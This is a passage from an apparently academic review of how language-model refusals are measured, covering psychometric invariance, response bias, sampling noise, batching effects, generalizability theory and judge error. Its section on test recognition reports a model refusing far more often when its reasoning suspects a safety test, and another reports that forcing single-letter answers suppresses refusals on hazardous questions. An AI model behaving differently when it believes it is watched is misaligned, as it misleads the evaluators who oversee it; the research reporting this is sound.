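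Researchers therefore have to make this defence before they see the data. For each context, they could write down whether refusals should rise, fall or stay the same, using a dated version of the developer's rules. From OpenAI's rules of October 2025, they could predict that a stated plan to build a bomb raises refusals of the volume question, and that a claim of historical interest doesn't lower refusals of the methamphetamine recipe. Random guessing among the three outcomes would get five predictions all right only once in 243 attempts, on average. Predictions of no change would need an equivalence test.

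Vague rules are less useful here. The date matters because developers can revise their rules after a bad result. The predictions should also include cases where the context view could plausibly fail. In DeflectBench, for example, it would have been easy to predict that models would help a debate coach more than a manipulator, but much harder to predict that Claude and GPT-5.5 would move in opposite directions when the prompt named no fallacy.

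## The view that trait models do not fit language models

All four views so far assume that methods designed for people can describe language models. The most sceptical view rejects this assumption. A sceptic can accept that a model's refusals are partly predictable and still deny that a trait level is a sensible way to describe them. Sceptics give several separate reasons for this, and some are much more serious problems for research on refusal than others.

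### Tests built for people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop AI-specific ones. They compare using human tests on AI to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and weight a test's items using answers from a defined group, such as English-speaking adults, so the same items may not measure the same thing in a language model.

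The team used a personality questionnaire to illustrate the problem. One item on its open-mindedness scale is about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. When the team gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times, with some randomness in its replies, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. This is a serious failure of metric invariance, which requires loadings to be equal for people and GPT-4. In GPT-4's answers, the item was also related almost as closely to neuroticism (0.24). The team had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

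But the two samples are not comparable. The human figures come from differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figures come from differences between 100 runs of one model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the answers would vary with mood and chance, and we would have little reason to expect that variation to follow personality traits. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

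Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, made a fairer comparison by treating each of 56 models as one respondent. They looked for response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. Questionnaires can reveal this bias because they contain items worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but someone who favours the "agree" end of the scale agrees with both.

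Under the team's measurement model, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ) / 2 of the variation between respondents, where ρ is the correlation, across respondents, between average answers to the two kinds of item. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in about 21,000 people and +0.68 in the language models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% between models. Across five personality traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open-weight ones but more biased than people.

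Repeating the test would not expose this problem. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* found models' profiles so reproducible that the researchers could identify a model from its answers. But Meyer and colleagues found that response bias is also stable within a model, so this bias alone could produce a recognisable profile.

Human personality may be the wrong thing to ask a model about. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces a questionnaire about things that models do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors, including guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests. Contreras then had 151 people rate a sample of the models' replies to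 everyday prompts.

The models' self-reported guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.16). Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded than average. Human raters and language-model judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded (0.63), so the behaviour itself was not hard to see.

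These results are a good reason not to ask models how strict they are. Refusal benchmarks instead record what a model does when it receives a request, as Contreras recommends for judging a model's caution. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue more generally that researchers can measure dispositions from behaviour without assuming that a model has a human-like mind.

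Scoring behaviour does not remove response bias, however. Meyer and colleagues also gave the models behavioural tasks, including choices between gambles, where a model may favour option B whichever gamble it stands for. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the share of reversed items had a correlation of −0.95 with how consistent the models' answers looked. Answers looked very consistent on tests with few or no reversed items, but this apparent consistency fell to about zero when half the items were reversed.

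A refusal benchmark made up only of harmful requests is like a questionnaire with no reversed items, and harmless requests serve as the reversed items. Meyer and colleagues estimate bias from the sum of the average answers to the two kinds of item, and the trait from the difference. Signal detection theory uses the same arithmetic, estimating strictness from the sum of the two refusal rates (on the z scale) and discernment from the difference. In the eight-benchmark study, refusals of harmful and harmless requests had a correlation of about 0.7. By Meyer and colleagues' formula, this means that "bias" accounts for 85% of the differences between models, about as much as in the personality tests.

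A general tendency to refuse whatever people ask, though, is more than an artefact of the test because it affects every user, whereas a tendency to choose high numbers matters only in a questionnaire. The pattern that undermines a personality score is therefore evidence for a trait of strictness, and it would mislead only someone who took strictness for an ability to recognise harm.

### Few test-takers, many of them related

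Psychologists usually calibrate a test on a large sample from a defined population. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that latent-trait models need relatively large samples to separate individual differences from measurement error. Thousands of language models exist, but Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the roughly 4,500 on one public leaderboard derive from very few original models. Nobody has defined the population that a sample of models should represent. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) had already raised the more basic question of whether two versions of a model, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, count as two people from one population.

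Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information related respondents provide. If a sample consists of groups of n members, and ρ is now the correlation between members of the same group, the design effect is

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Dividing the sample size by DEFF gives the equivalent number of independent respondents for estimating an average. Suppose a study has 60 models, six from each of ten developers. If ρ is 0.5, DEFF is 3.5 and the 60 models are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, they are equivalent to only 12. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) discuss this formula in *GYROval* and warn that with 11 to 20 models, significance tests designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

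Different software won't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods of fitting IRT models can become unworkable on large benchmarks, which have far more items than a typical human test, and that faster methods can be unreliable when few language models have been tested.

Researchers can at least avoid overstating their certainty. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses mixed-effects models, which account for what related results have in common instead of treating them as independent evidence. This makes the error margins more realistic, but researchers still can't tell what a developer outside the sample would have done.

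The better reply is that many questions about refusal don't involve a population. Someone choosing between two models needs to know how those two behave, and can send each thousands of prompts. An experiment on wording can compare each model with itself. The objection is much more serious for studies that try to determine how many traits there are, because the sample of models limits what they can find. It weakens the multilingual evidence for a single trait, which came from 16 models and five developers, more than it weakens the wording experiments.

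### Differences between models and structure within one

Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. A pattern across people can be the reverse of the pattern within each of them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that a factor that describes how people differ from one another need not exist inside any one of them or explain why a person's behaviour changes.

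The same could be true of refusal. These are invented refusal rates for three models under two system prompts:

| Model | Weapons, prompt 1 | Drugs, prompt 1 | Weapons, prompt 2 | Drugs, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Under either prompt, the models that refuse more requests about weapons also refuse more about drugs. The correlation across models is exactly 1, so a factor analysis would find a single trait. But within each model, switching prompts lowers one refusal rate by 20 points and raises the other by 20. The two tendencies could be separate within each model and correlate across models only because cautious developers train both into their models.

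This would matter for validity in the causal sense, since a test can't measure something that doesn't exist, however orderly its scores are. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about "reasoning", which may be a collection of independent abilities. The GPT-4 demonstration by Sühr and colleagues has the reverse problem, because it searches the variation within a single model for a structure that psychologists found in differences between people.

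The objection hardly matters when the goal is to rank models. Model C is stricter than model A under both prompts, and a buyer can rely on that whatever the cause. The objection matters when someone predicts the effect of changing a model, because differences between models can't establish, for example, that training a model to refuse requests about weapons will also make it stricter about drugs.

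But such predictions are easier to test on models than on people. Sühr and colleagues recall that psychologists needed decades of experiments to show that working memory is distinct from short-term memory. Researchers can change a language model directly and observe which of its refusals change together. Some results of this kind favour a trait within the model. When Gupta and Tanwisuth changed the system prompt, strictness shifted the same way in all 13 of their models, and researchers who alter a model's internal activity have found directions in that activity that raise many kinds of refusal. However, Gupta and Tanwisuth combined all harmful requests into one rate, so their results could not show a trade-off between weapons and drugs like the one in the table. A more direct test would be to train several copies of one model, each to refuse requests on a different subject, and measure how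 far the change spreads to the other subjects.

### When too much and too little are both wrong

In the two-parameter model, the curve always rises with the trait level. This makes sense for ability, because knowing more mathematics doesn't make anyone worse at a mathematics question. But a model that refuses everything is useless, so a critic could say a rising curve is the wrong shape for refusal.

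*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) develops a two-sided alternative for propensities, its term for systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. Each item has an ideal band of trait levels, and a model is likely to succeed only if its level lies within that band. In one example, a system that tends to choose red things must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias towards red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias does, so that item has a wider band.

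For a band from l to u, the probability of success is

P(success) = logistic(s(θ − l)) × logistic(s(u − θ)) / logistic(sr)²

Here r is half the width of the band, and s = a + exp(1/r) − 1 is an adjusted slope. The adjustment makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability near 0.5 at the edges. The first factor is small when θ is too low, and the second is small when θ is too high. Dividing by the last term makes the probability exactly 1 at the centre of the band.

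Suppose the band runs from −1 to 1 and a = 1. Then r = 1, s = 2.718, and the divisor is 0.938² = 0.880. The model gives these probabilities:

| Trait level θ | First factor | Second factor | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (centre) | 0.938 | 0.938 | 1.00 |
| 1 (edge) | 0.996 | 0.500 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.062 | 0.07 |

The curve is symmetrical, so a model at −2 also succeeds only 7% of the time. A failure on this item therefore doesn't show whether the model has too much of the tendency or too little. Researchers need items with different bands to find out.

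The objection is mistaken because the usual refusal curve plots the probability that a model refuses, not the probability that it responds well. A stricter model should be more likely to refuse any request, including those it ought to answer, so the curve should rise with strictness.

Even if researchers score correct responses instead, most items don't need a two-sided curve. More strictness always helps on a plainly harmful request, so the curve rises, and always hurts on a plainly harmless one, so the curve falls. The rising curve is a band with no upper limit, and the falling curve is a band with no lower limit. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that removing either limit turns their formula back into the two-parameter model. A two-sided item is one where the best reply lies between refusal and full help, such as a question about an overdose that calls for safety advice but not a lethal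 dose. Labelling replies only as "refused" or "not refused" can't identify that middle reply, whatever the shape of the curve. The objection does hold against treating a high trait level as a good result.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions beyond one's knowledge), but not refusal. Holding back when unsure, the opposite of ultracrepidarianism, resembles refusal but concerns ignorance rather than harm. The team used AI tools to generate about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each tendency, checked them, and had GPT-4.1 rate the band of each question using written rubrics. Because the bands come from the rubrics, a model's estimated level doesn't depend on which other models were in the study. This would avoid the problem of small and related samples, but the results depend on the quality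 of GPT-4.1's ratings.

The researchers used system prompts to push 12 models towards seven levels of each tendency, from −3 to 3. For most combinations of model and tendency, the estimates had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the instructed levels. One exception was a model whose estimated introversion barely responded to the instructions (0.12).

The evidence that this helps on new tasks is more modest. The team took six existing benchmarks and predicted which questions each model would get right, first from ratings of the abilities the questions required and then with ratings of the relevant tendencies added. On benchmarks excluded from the predictor's training, the added ratings raised the average AUC by 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from benchmarks used in training, the gain was only 0.0015, which could be due to chance. Because the added ratings described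 the questions rather than the models' estimated levels, this tests only indirectly whether those levels carry over to new tasks.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies, including competitiveness, altruism and Machiavellianism, but not refusal. A language model wrote the 8,376 items, each with an intended band. A second model judged each item's band without seeing the intended one. It matched both ends exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This checks the items' consistency, but the team has not yet used the items to measure any model. Every intended band extends to one end of the scale, so an ordinary rising or falling curve would describe these items about as well as the two-sided one.

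### Whether strict invariance asks too much

Scalar invariance, which is needed to compare averages, is a demanding standard that surveys of people often fail, especially when they cover many countries. Perhaps researchers should not reject a refusal benchmark for failing it too. Welzel and colleagues argued in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021) that failures of invariance in surveys of values reveal little and do little damage, but Meuleman and colleagues disagreed in *Why Measurement Invariance Is Important in Comparative Research* (2022).

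Part of the dispute is about what happens when a country's average answer is close to the end of a scale. The answers then have little room to vary, so the correlations between items shrink. Welzel and colleagues pointed out that an invariance test can then fail even though people in every country understand the questions in the same way. Meuleman and colleagues replied that factor models for ordered categories already account for such limits. On refusal, Meuleman and colleagues seem to have the better case. IRT curves flatten near 0 and 1, so IRT models already predict weak correlations between items that nearly every language model refuses. However, the estimates for such items are still imprecise because there are too few compliant replies.

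Welzel and colleagues also questioned whether a value score has to reflect a single underlying cause. It could instead be a composite that researchers define, just as a cost-of-living index combines rent and food prices whether or not they rise together. Meuleman and colleagues objected that this interpretation of values had too little theory behind it and makes an instrument harder to validate. A composite is a reasonable choice for refusal, because a regulator might want to know how often a model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests, even if the refusals have no common cause. But each item still has to keep its meaning. If a question is mistranslated, like the one about hot-wiring a car, that language's composite includes responses to a different request.

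Welzel and colleagues argued that scores without invariance still correlate with other characteristics of countries as theory predicts. But a bias can distort comparisons of averages without changing correlations. Suppose that a Russian translation raises every model's refusal rate by 20 percentage points without making any request more suspicious. The models' ranking and its correlations with other measures stay the same, but anyone who compares the Russian and English rates will draw the wrong conclusion.

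Didenko and colleagues found something similar in models' cultural values. They gave 20 models scenarios with two acceptable options, and gave 11 of them a Russian translation too. The models kept their relative order across roles, topics, languages and randomness settings, even when absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. The paper also cites a study of emotion and personality in nine models across five deployment contexts, where rankings were less stable. Agreement between rankings averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 and was as low as 0.36 for one trait.

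How much invariance a study needs therefore depends on what it claims. A shift that affects all models equally doesn't change their ranking within one language, but it does distort a comparison of refusal rates between languages. Many survey researchers accept a compromise called partial invariance, in which some items must work alike in every group and the rest can have parameters that differ between groups. Zhang and colleagues' 40 anchor prompts are an example. Partial invariance is easier for a benchmark to meet than full scalar invariance, but the result then depends heavily on a few items, which are hard to choose well when many prompts shift in the same direction.

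## How much inconsistency is noise

The five views explain inconsistent answers differently, but some of the inconsistency is chance. A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it can refuse a prompt on one try and answer the same prompt on the next. Before attributing a changed answer to a trait, a surface cue or a sensible policy, a researcher needs to know how often the answer changes when the same prompt is repeated.

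### The repeat-draw baseline

If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, the probability that exactly one of two independent replies to that prompt is a refusal is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p = 0.5, 18% when p = 0.9 and 2% when p = 0.99. A researcher who tests two wordings of a borderline request, sending each once, may get a refusal to only one of them half the time even if the wording has no effect.

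Suppose the two wordings have different refusal probabilities, p₁ and p₂. A reply to one wording and a reply to the other disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average disagreement between repeats of the same wording leaves exactly (p₁ − p₂)², and only this excess is evidence of a wording effect. In the filing-cabinet example, a model refused the first wording with probability 0.82 and the second with probability 0.50, so its answers to the two wordings disagree 50% of the time. Repeats disagree 30% of the time for the first wording and 50% for the second, an average of 40%, so the excess is 10 percentage points.

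A 32-point effect on the refusal rate thus adds only 10 points to the disagreement, so counting flips is an insensitive way to detect wording effects. Comparing refusal rates over many repeats is better. One advantage of measuring the excess disagreement is that effects in opposite directions can't cancel out, because each is squared. In the earlier example, the model changed its decision on 25% of the 300 paired requests. If repeats of the same wording changed 18% of decisions, the remaining 7 points would imply a typical shift of about 26 points in a request's refusal rate.

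### What averaging removes

If a score based on one reply per prompt has a reliability of 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.56 with three replies per prompt and 0.81 with ten. Averaging replies reduces chance error because the errors in separate replies are independent, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a prompt's wording, which recurs in every reply to that wording.

Suppose that 30% of the variation in single replies comes from models' general tendencies to refuse, 10% from their particular reactions to the wording, and 60% from chance. Averaging ten replies to one wording cuts the chance part from 60 to 6, so the general tendency makes up 30 of the remaining 46 parts, or 65%. Unlimited replies to that wording would raise this only to 30 of 40, or 75%. One reply to each of ten wordings also cuts the wording part from 10 to 1, so the general tendency makes up 30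 of 37 parts, or 81%, with only ten replies. Repeating a single wording can also make the measurement look more reliable than it is, because each model's reaction to the wording appears every time. Here, two batches of ten replies to the same wording would correlate at 0.87.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a similar distinction for tests of ability. Prediction noise comes from different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise. On a programming test with 164 questions, if researchers treat two models' scores as unrelated, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different. If they compare the models question by question and average repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Refusal tests probably gain less from repeats, because most models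 refuse plainly harmful prompts nearly every time, which leaves little random variation to average out.

### Seeds and temperature

Two settings control the randomness of a model's replies. The temperature determines how readily the model picks less likely words, and the seed is a number that starts the sequence of random choices. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, using four temperatures and five seeds per temperature, which produced 70,080 replies. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows the share of prompts whose replies did not all get the same label.

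| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

These rates are higher than the repeat-draw baseline because a single odd reply counts as a flip. A model that refuses a prompt 95% of the time has a 64% chance of complying at least once in 20 replies. The right comparison for disagreement between two wordings is how often two replies to the same prompt disagree. Larsen's averages imply that for Llama this was at least 12% of the time at temperature 1 and at least 2.5% at temperature 0.

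The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. For 89% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. Many flips were between refusal and partial help. Across the four models, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as full help, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal.

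Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a study pools several temperatures. For Llama, the label of a single reply matched the most common label among the five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These recommendations suit studies that need only a model's usual answer, but a study of wording has to estimate the probability of refusal. With ten replies per wording and a probability near 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two wordings is about 22 percentage points, so only a very large effect would be visible on one request, and smaller effects would show up only in averages over many requests.

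### Batches and temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 hides uncertainty more than it removes it, because the model then always picks its most likely next word. If a rewording lowers the chance of a refusal from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer at temperature 0 may flip, although the model's tendency to refuse has hardly changed. Several of the paraphrase studies described earlier used the least random setting, so some of their flips may come from shifts this small.

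Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies either. In Larsen's study, Llama gave the same text with all five seeds for 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 18%. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, attributes such differences to the way servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with demand. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two words are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

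*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching affects refusals by giving three small models the same prompts at temperature 0 under different batch conditions. The label changed for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ability questions, which suggested that refusals were especially fragile. But Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a refusal that the model had rephrased. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, though only one person did the checking.

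In an extension to 15 models, safety and ability labels changed about equally often (a ratio of 0.94). Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%, and models whose text changed more under batching also had more changed refusals. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases with software that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size, the number of changed labels fell from 22 to zero. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), such software slows a model down by about 34% on average. For most studies of refusal, batch effects are too small to justify that slowdown, and random sampling changes far more answers.

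### Dividing the variance

Generalizability theory extends the idea of reliability to several sources of variation at once. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it for cases like essay examinations, where a grade depends on the student, the topic and the examiner. A researcher puts every model through every combination of conditions, then estimates how much variance comes from the models, how much from each condition, and how much from interactions between them. For models tested in nₛ settings on n_b benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient is

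G = V(m) / [V(m) + V(ms)/nₛ + V(mb)/n_b + V(msb)/(nₛn_b)]

V(m) is the variance between models' overall levels. V(ms) is the variance from models reacting differently to settings, and V(mb) is the same for benchmarks. V(msb) is the remaining variance, including chance. G runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means models would keep their relative positions under other settings and benchmarks of the same kind. A setting that makes every model equally stricter doesn't lower G, because the relative positions stay the same. In the earlier formula for wordings, γ would have no effect on G, while a large δ would reduce it.

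Because each interaction has its own divisor, the formula shows which additions to a study would help. Researchers call this calculation a decision study. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies it to benchmarks scored by language models and points out that only adding judges, not items, can reduce the variance from judges favouring particular systems.

### Six models in four settings

The largest application to safety so far is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). A scaffold is a program that wraps around a model and organises its work, for example by splitting a task into parts. The study tested six models, each on largely the same items in four settings. The models were Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

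- In the direct setting, the model received the item and answered it.
- In the ReAct setting, it could reason in steps and use simple tools.
- In the multi-agent setting, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first could revise it.
- In the map-reduce setting, the model split the item into sub-questions, answered them separately and combined the results.

The four benchmarks tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and refusal. The refusal items came from XSTest and OR-Bench, and a reply counted as safe if the model refused a harmful request or answered a harmless one. After exclusions, 60,112 scored replies remained.

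The average safe rate was 75.9% in the direct setting, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered scores on bias and truthfulness but raised them by about 8 points on refusal. Part of the drop was an artifact of the design, because three benchmarks were multiple-choice and splitting the task usually removed the answer options from the sub-questions.

Averages also hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras divided the variation in the individual scores as follows:

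| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 77.6% |

The remainder includes differences in difficulty between items in the same benchmark, so it is not all noise. Comparing all the models' replies to an item would show how hard it is overall. But each model answered each item only once per setting, so the data can't separate a model's particular reaction to an item in one setting from chance.

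The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. If the estimate of 0.251 is accurate, a model's average over these four benchmarks and settings poorly predicts its standing on a similar set. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient only to 0.51.

However, the interval is too wide to support even the claim that the average is a poor guide, because it includes values at which a composite score would be useless and values at which it would be very good. The analysis covers only five models because Gemini had no valid sycophancy data. Gringras calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from these five, with repeats allowed, and recalculating G. Fewer than 4% of such draws contain all five models, so the results vary widely. The lower end is probably exactly 0 because variance estimates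 can be negative in small samples, and researchers usually set negative estimates to zero, as in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring.

The estimate also depends heavily on which data are included. It rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and fell to zero when Gringras restored the excluded data. The study therefore gives no grounds for trusting a single safety score, although it doesn't show that such a score is worthless. Gringras reasonably advises against using one to decide whether to release a model.

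This analysis also reveals little about refusal as a trait, since three of the four benchmarks measure other things. A low G wouldn't mean that the scores were mostly chance, because the largest source of variance (59%) was that different models did well on different benchmarks. One would expect this if bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal are separate traits.

### Answer format

The answer format can change a model's refusals far more than random sampling does. Gringras gave five models 220 matched items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. In open-ended form, sycophancy scores were 19.6 points higher and scores on a general knowledge test were 9.2 points lower. However, a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

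Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, measured refusals on the 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in WMDP. They asked the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 each question several times in open-ended form. Llama 3.1 refused about 10% of the time and Qwen 3 about 1%. When the models had to reply with a single letter, both almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open-ended form. They also chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on the rest.

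The multiple-choice options alone did not cause this. The team took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form and showed the options each time. With no instruction about the format, the probability that Llama's reply would begin like a refusal was about 0.5. An instruction to give only a letter lowered it to about 0.05. In the models' internal activity, choosing a letter seemed to compete with refusing, but the evidence was clear only in Llama.

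Both models are small, and it is uncertain how far the result extends to larger ones. If it holds for them, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge measures only knowledge, and its scores shouldn't count as evidence about refusal. Collecting more replies per question would only measure the near-zero refusal rate more precisely.

### When the model takes the prompt for a test

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the request may be a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied this in Qwen3-32B in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. They collected 500 replies to each of the 55 harmful prompts that most often led to such remarks.

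| What the reasoning mentions | Share of replies | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65% | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 10% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 11% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7% | 54.1% |
| A test of no stated kind | 4% | 77.2% |

The rest were too short to classify. The model refused more than twice as often when it wrote that someone was testing its safety as when it mentioned no test. If recognising a test makes models refuse more, benchmarks will overstate how often they refuse in ordinary use. Rewording a request could also change refusals just by making the request look more or less like a benchmark item.

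The figures don't establish that recognition causes refusal. A blatantly harmful request may lead the model both to suspect a test and to refuse. The gap shrinks from 45 points to 35 when every prompt counts equally, so some of it comes from differences between prompts. Even for a single prompt, the model may already be likely to refuse when it writes the remark.

Zhuang and Aranguri tested this by inserting remarks about testing into the model's reasoning. The insertions changed how often it complied, but the paper's descriptions of the direction of the change contradict each other, so the experiment doesn't resolve the question. The main results also come from one model and from prompts selected because they often produced such remarks, so they are a poor estimate of how common the effect is.

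### Judge error that looks like DIF

A judge's mistakes can create apparent differences in refusal rates where none exist. Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests under each of two wordings, but opens more of its answers with a warning under the second. If the judge mistakes some of these answers for refusals, the measured refusal rate will be higher for the second wording.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
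|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 40% | 40% |
| Refusals labelled as refusals | 95% | 95% |
| Answers labelled as refusals | 5% | 20% |
| Observed refusal rate | 41% | 50% |

The judge is correct about 90% of the time overall, but its errors account for the entire 9-point gap. The error looks like a general effect of the wording if the warnings appear in replies to every request, and like DIF if they appear only for some requests. It can also look like DIF between developers if one company's models tend to begin replies with warnings on certain topics. Collecting more replies will make the false result more statistically significant.

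Epidemiologists have long known of this problem from medical tests that are less accurate for some groups of patients. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies their results to language models, with prompt conditions in place of patient groups. The bias depends on how the judge's errors differ between conditions, so overall accuracy doesn't reveal it. A judge with the same error rates in both conditions creates no false gap, but it shrinks real ones. If it labelled 95% of refusals and 5% of answers as refusals in both wordings, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 18.

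Judges perform differently on different kinds of reply. In Kim and Kim's validation, a judge was 98% accurate on replies to harmful requests. On replies to harmless questions, its agreement with human labels was only 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge they designed for those replies reached 0.81. A study that used the first judge for both kinds of request might therefore find a false difference between them.

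The choice of judge can reverse a result. Gringras found that identifying refusals with keywords instead of a language model would have changed four of five exploratory findings. Language-model judges also disagree with each other. In a check on 200 of the replies, GPT-5.2's labels agreed closely with the original ones on social bias (kappa 0.93) but much less on refusal (0.49). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging, finding fairly stable agreement on refusals across languages for requests about violence, but less on broader criteria such as safety.

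Having the same judge label a reply again does little to reduce measurement error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges label 141 replies to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Random variation in repeated labels from the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%.

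Researchers sometimes test their conclusions by adding random errors to the labels. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) did this 1,000 times and found that the ranking of models barely changed. As the paper acknowledges, such a test can't rule out systematic bias, which causes false DIF.

A better check is to have people label a random sample of replies from each wording and each developer, without seeing which is which. The researcher can then estimate the judge's error rates separately for each group and correct the observed rates:

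true rate = (observed rate − e) / (s − e)

Here s is the share of actual refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and e is the share of answers that it mislabels as refusals. For the second wording above, the formula gives (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.40, the true rate. Hand-labelling about 100 answers per wording would usually be enough to detect a difference in e as large as 5% versus 20%, but detecting smaller differences takes many more.

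## What inconsistent refusals show about learned values

A learned value here means a disposition to refuse a request because it is harmful, which should carry over when the request is reworded. If a model refuses a request in one wording but grants an equivalent request in another, a common argument is that it must have learned cues rather than a value, because the harm is the same both times and so can't be why it refused.

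Inconsistent refusals don't directly show whether a model has learned a value, because at least four kinds of model would produce them. The first has a stable value but judges harm imprecisely, so it refuses some borderline requests and answers others. The second responds only to cues, not to the harm itself. The third recognises the harm, but that recognition is only weakly linked to refusal, so some wordings don't trigger a refusal. The fourth follows a context-sensitive policy and responds to a relevant difference between requests that the researcher missed.

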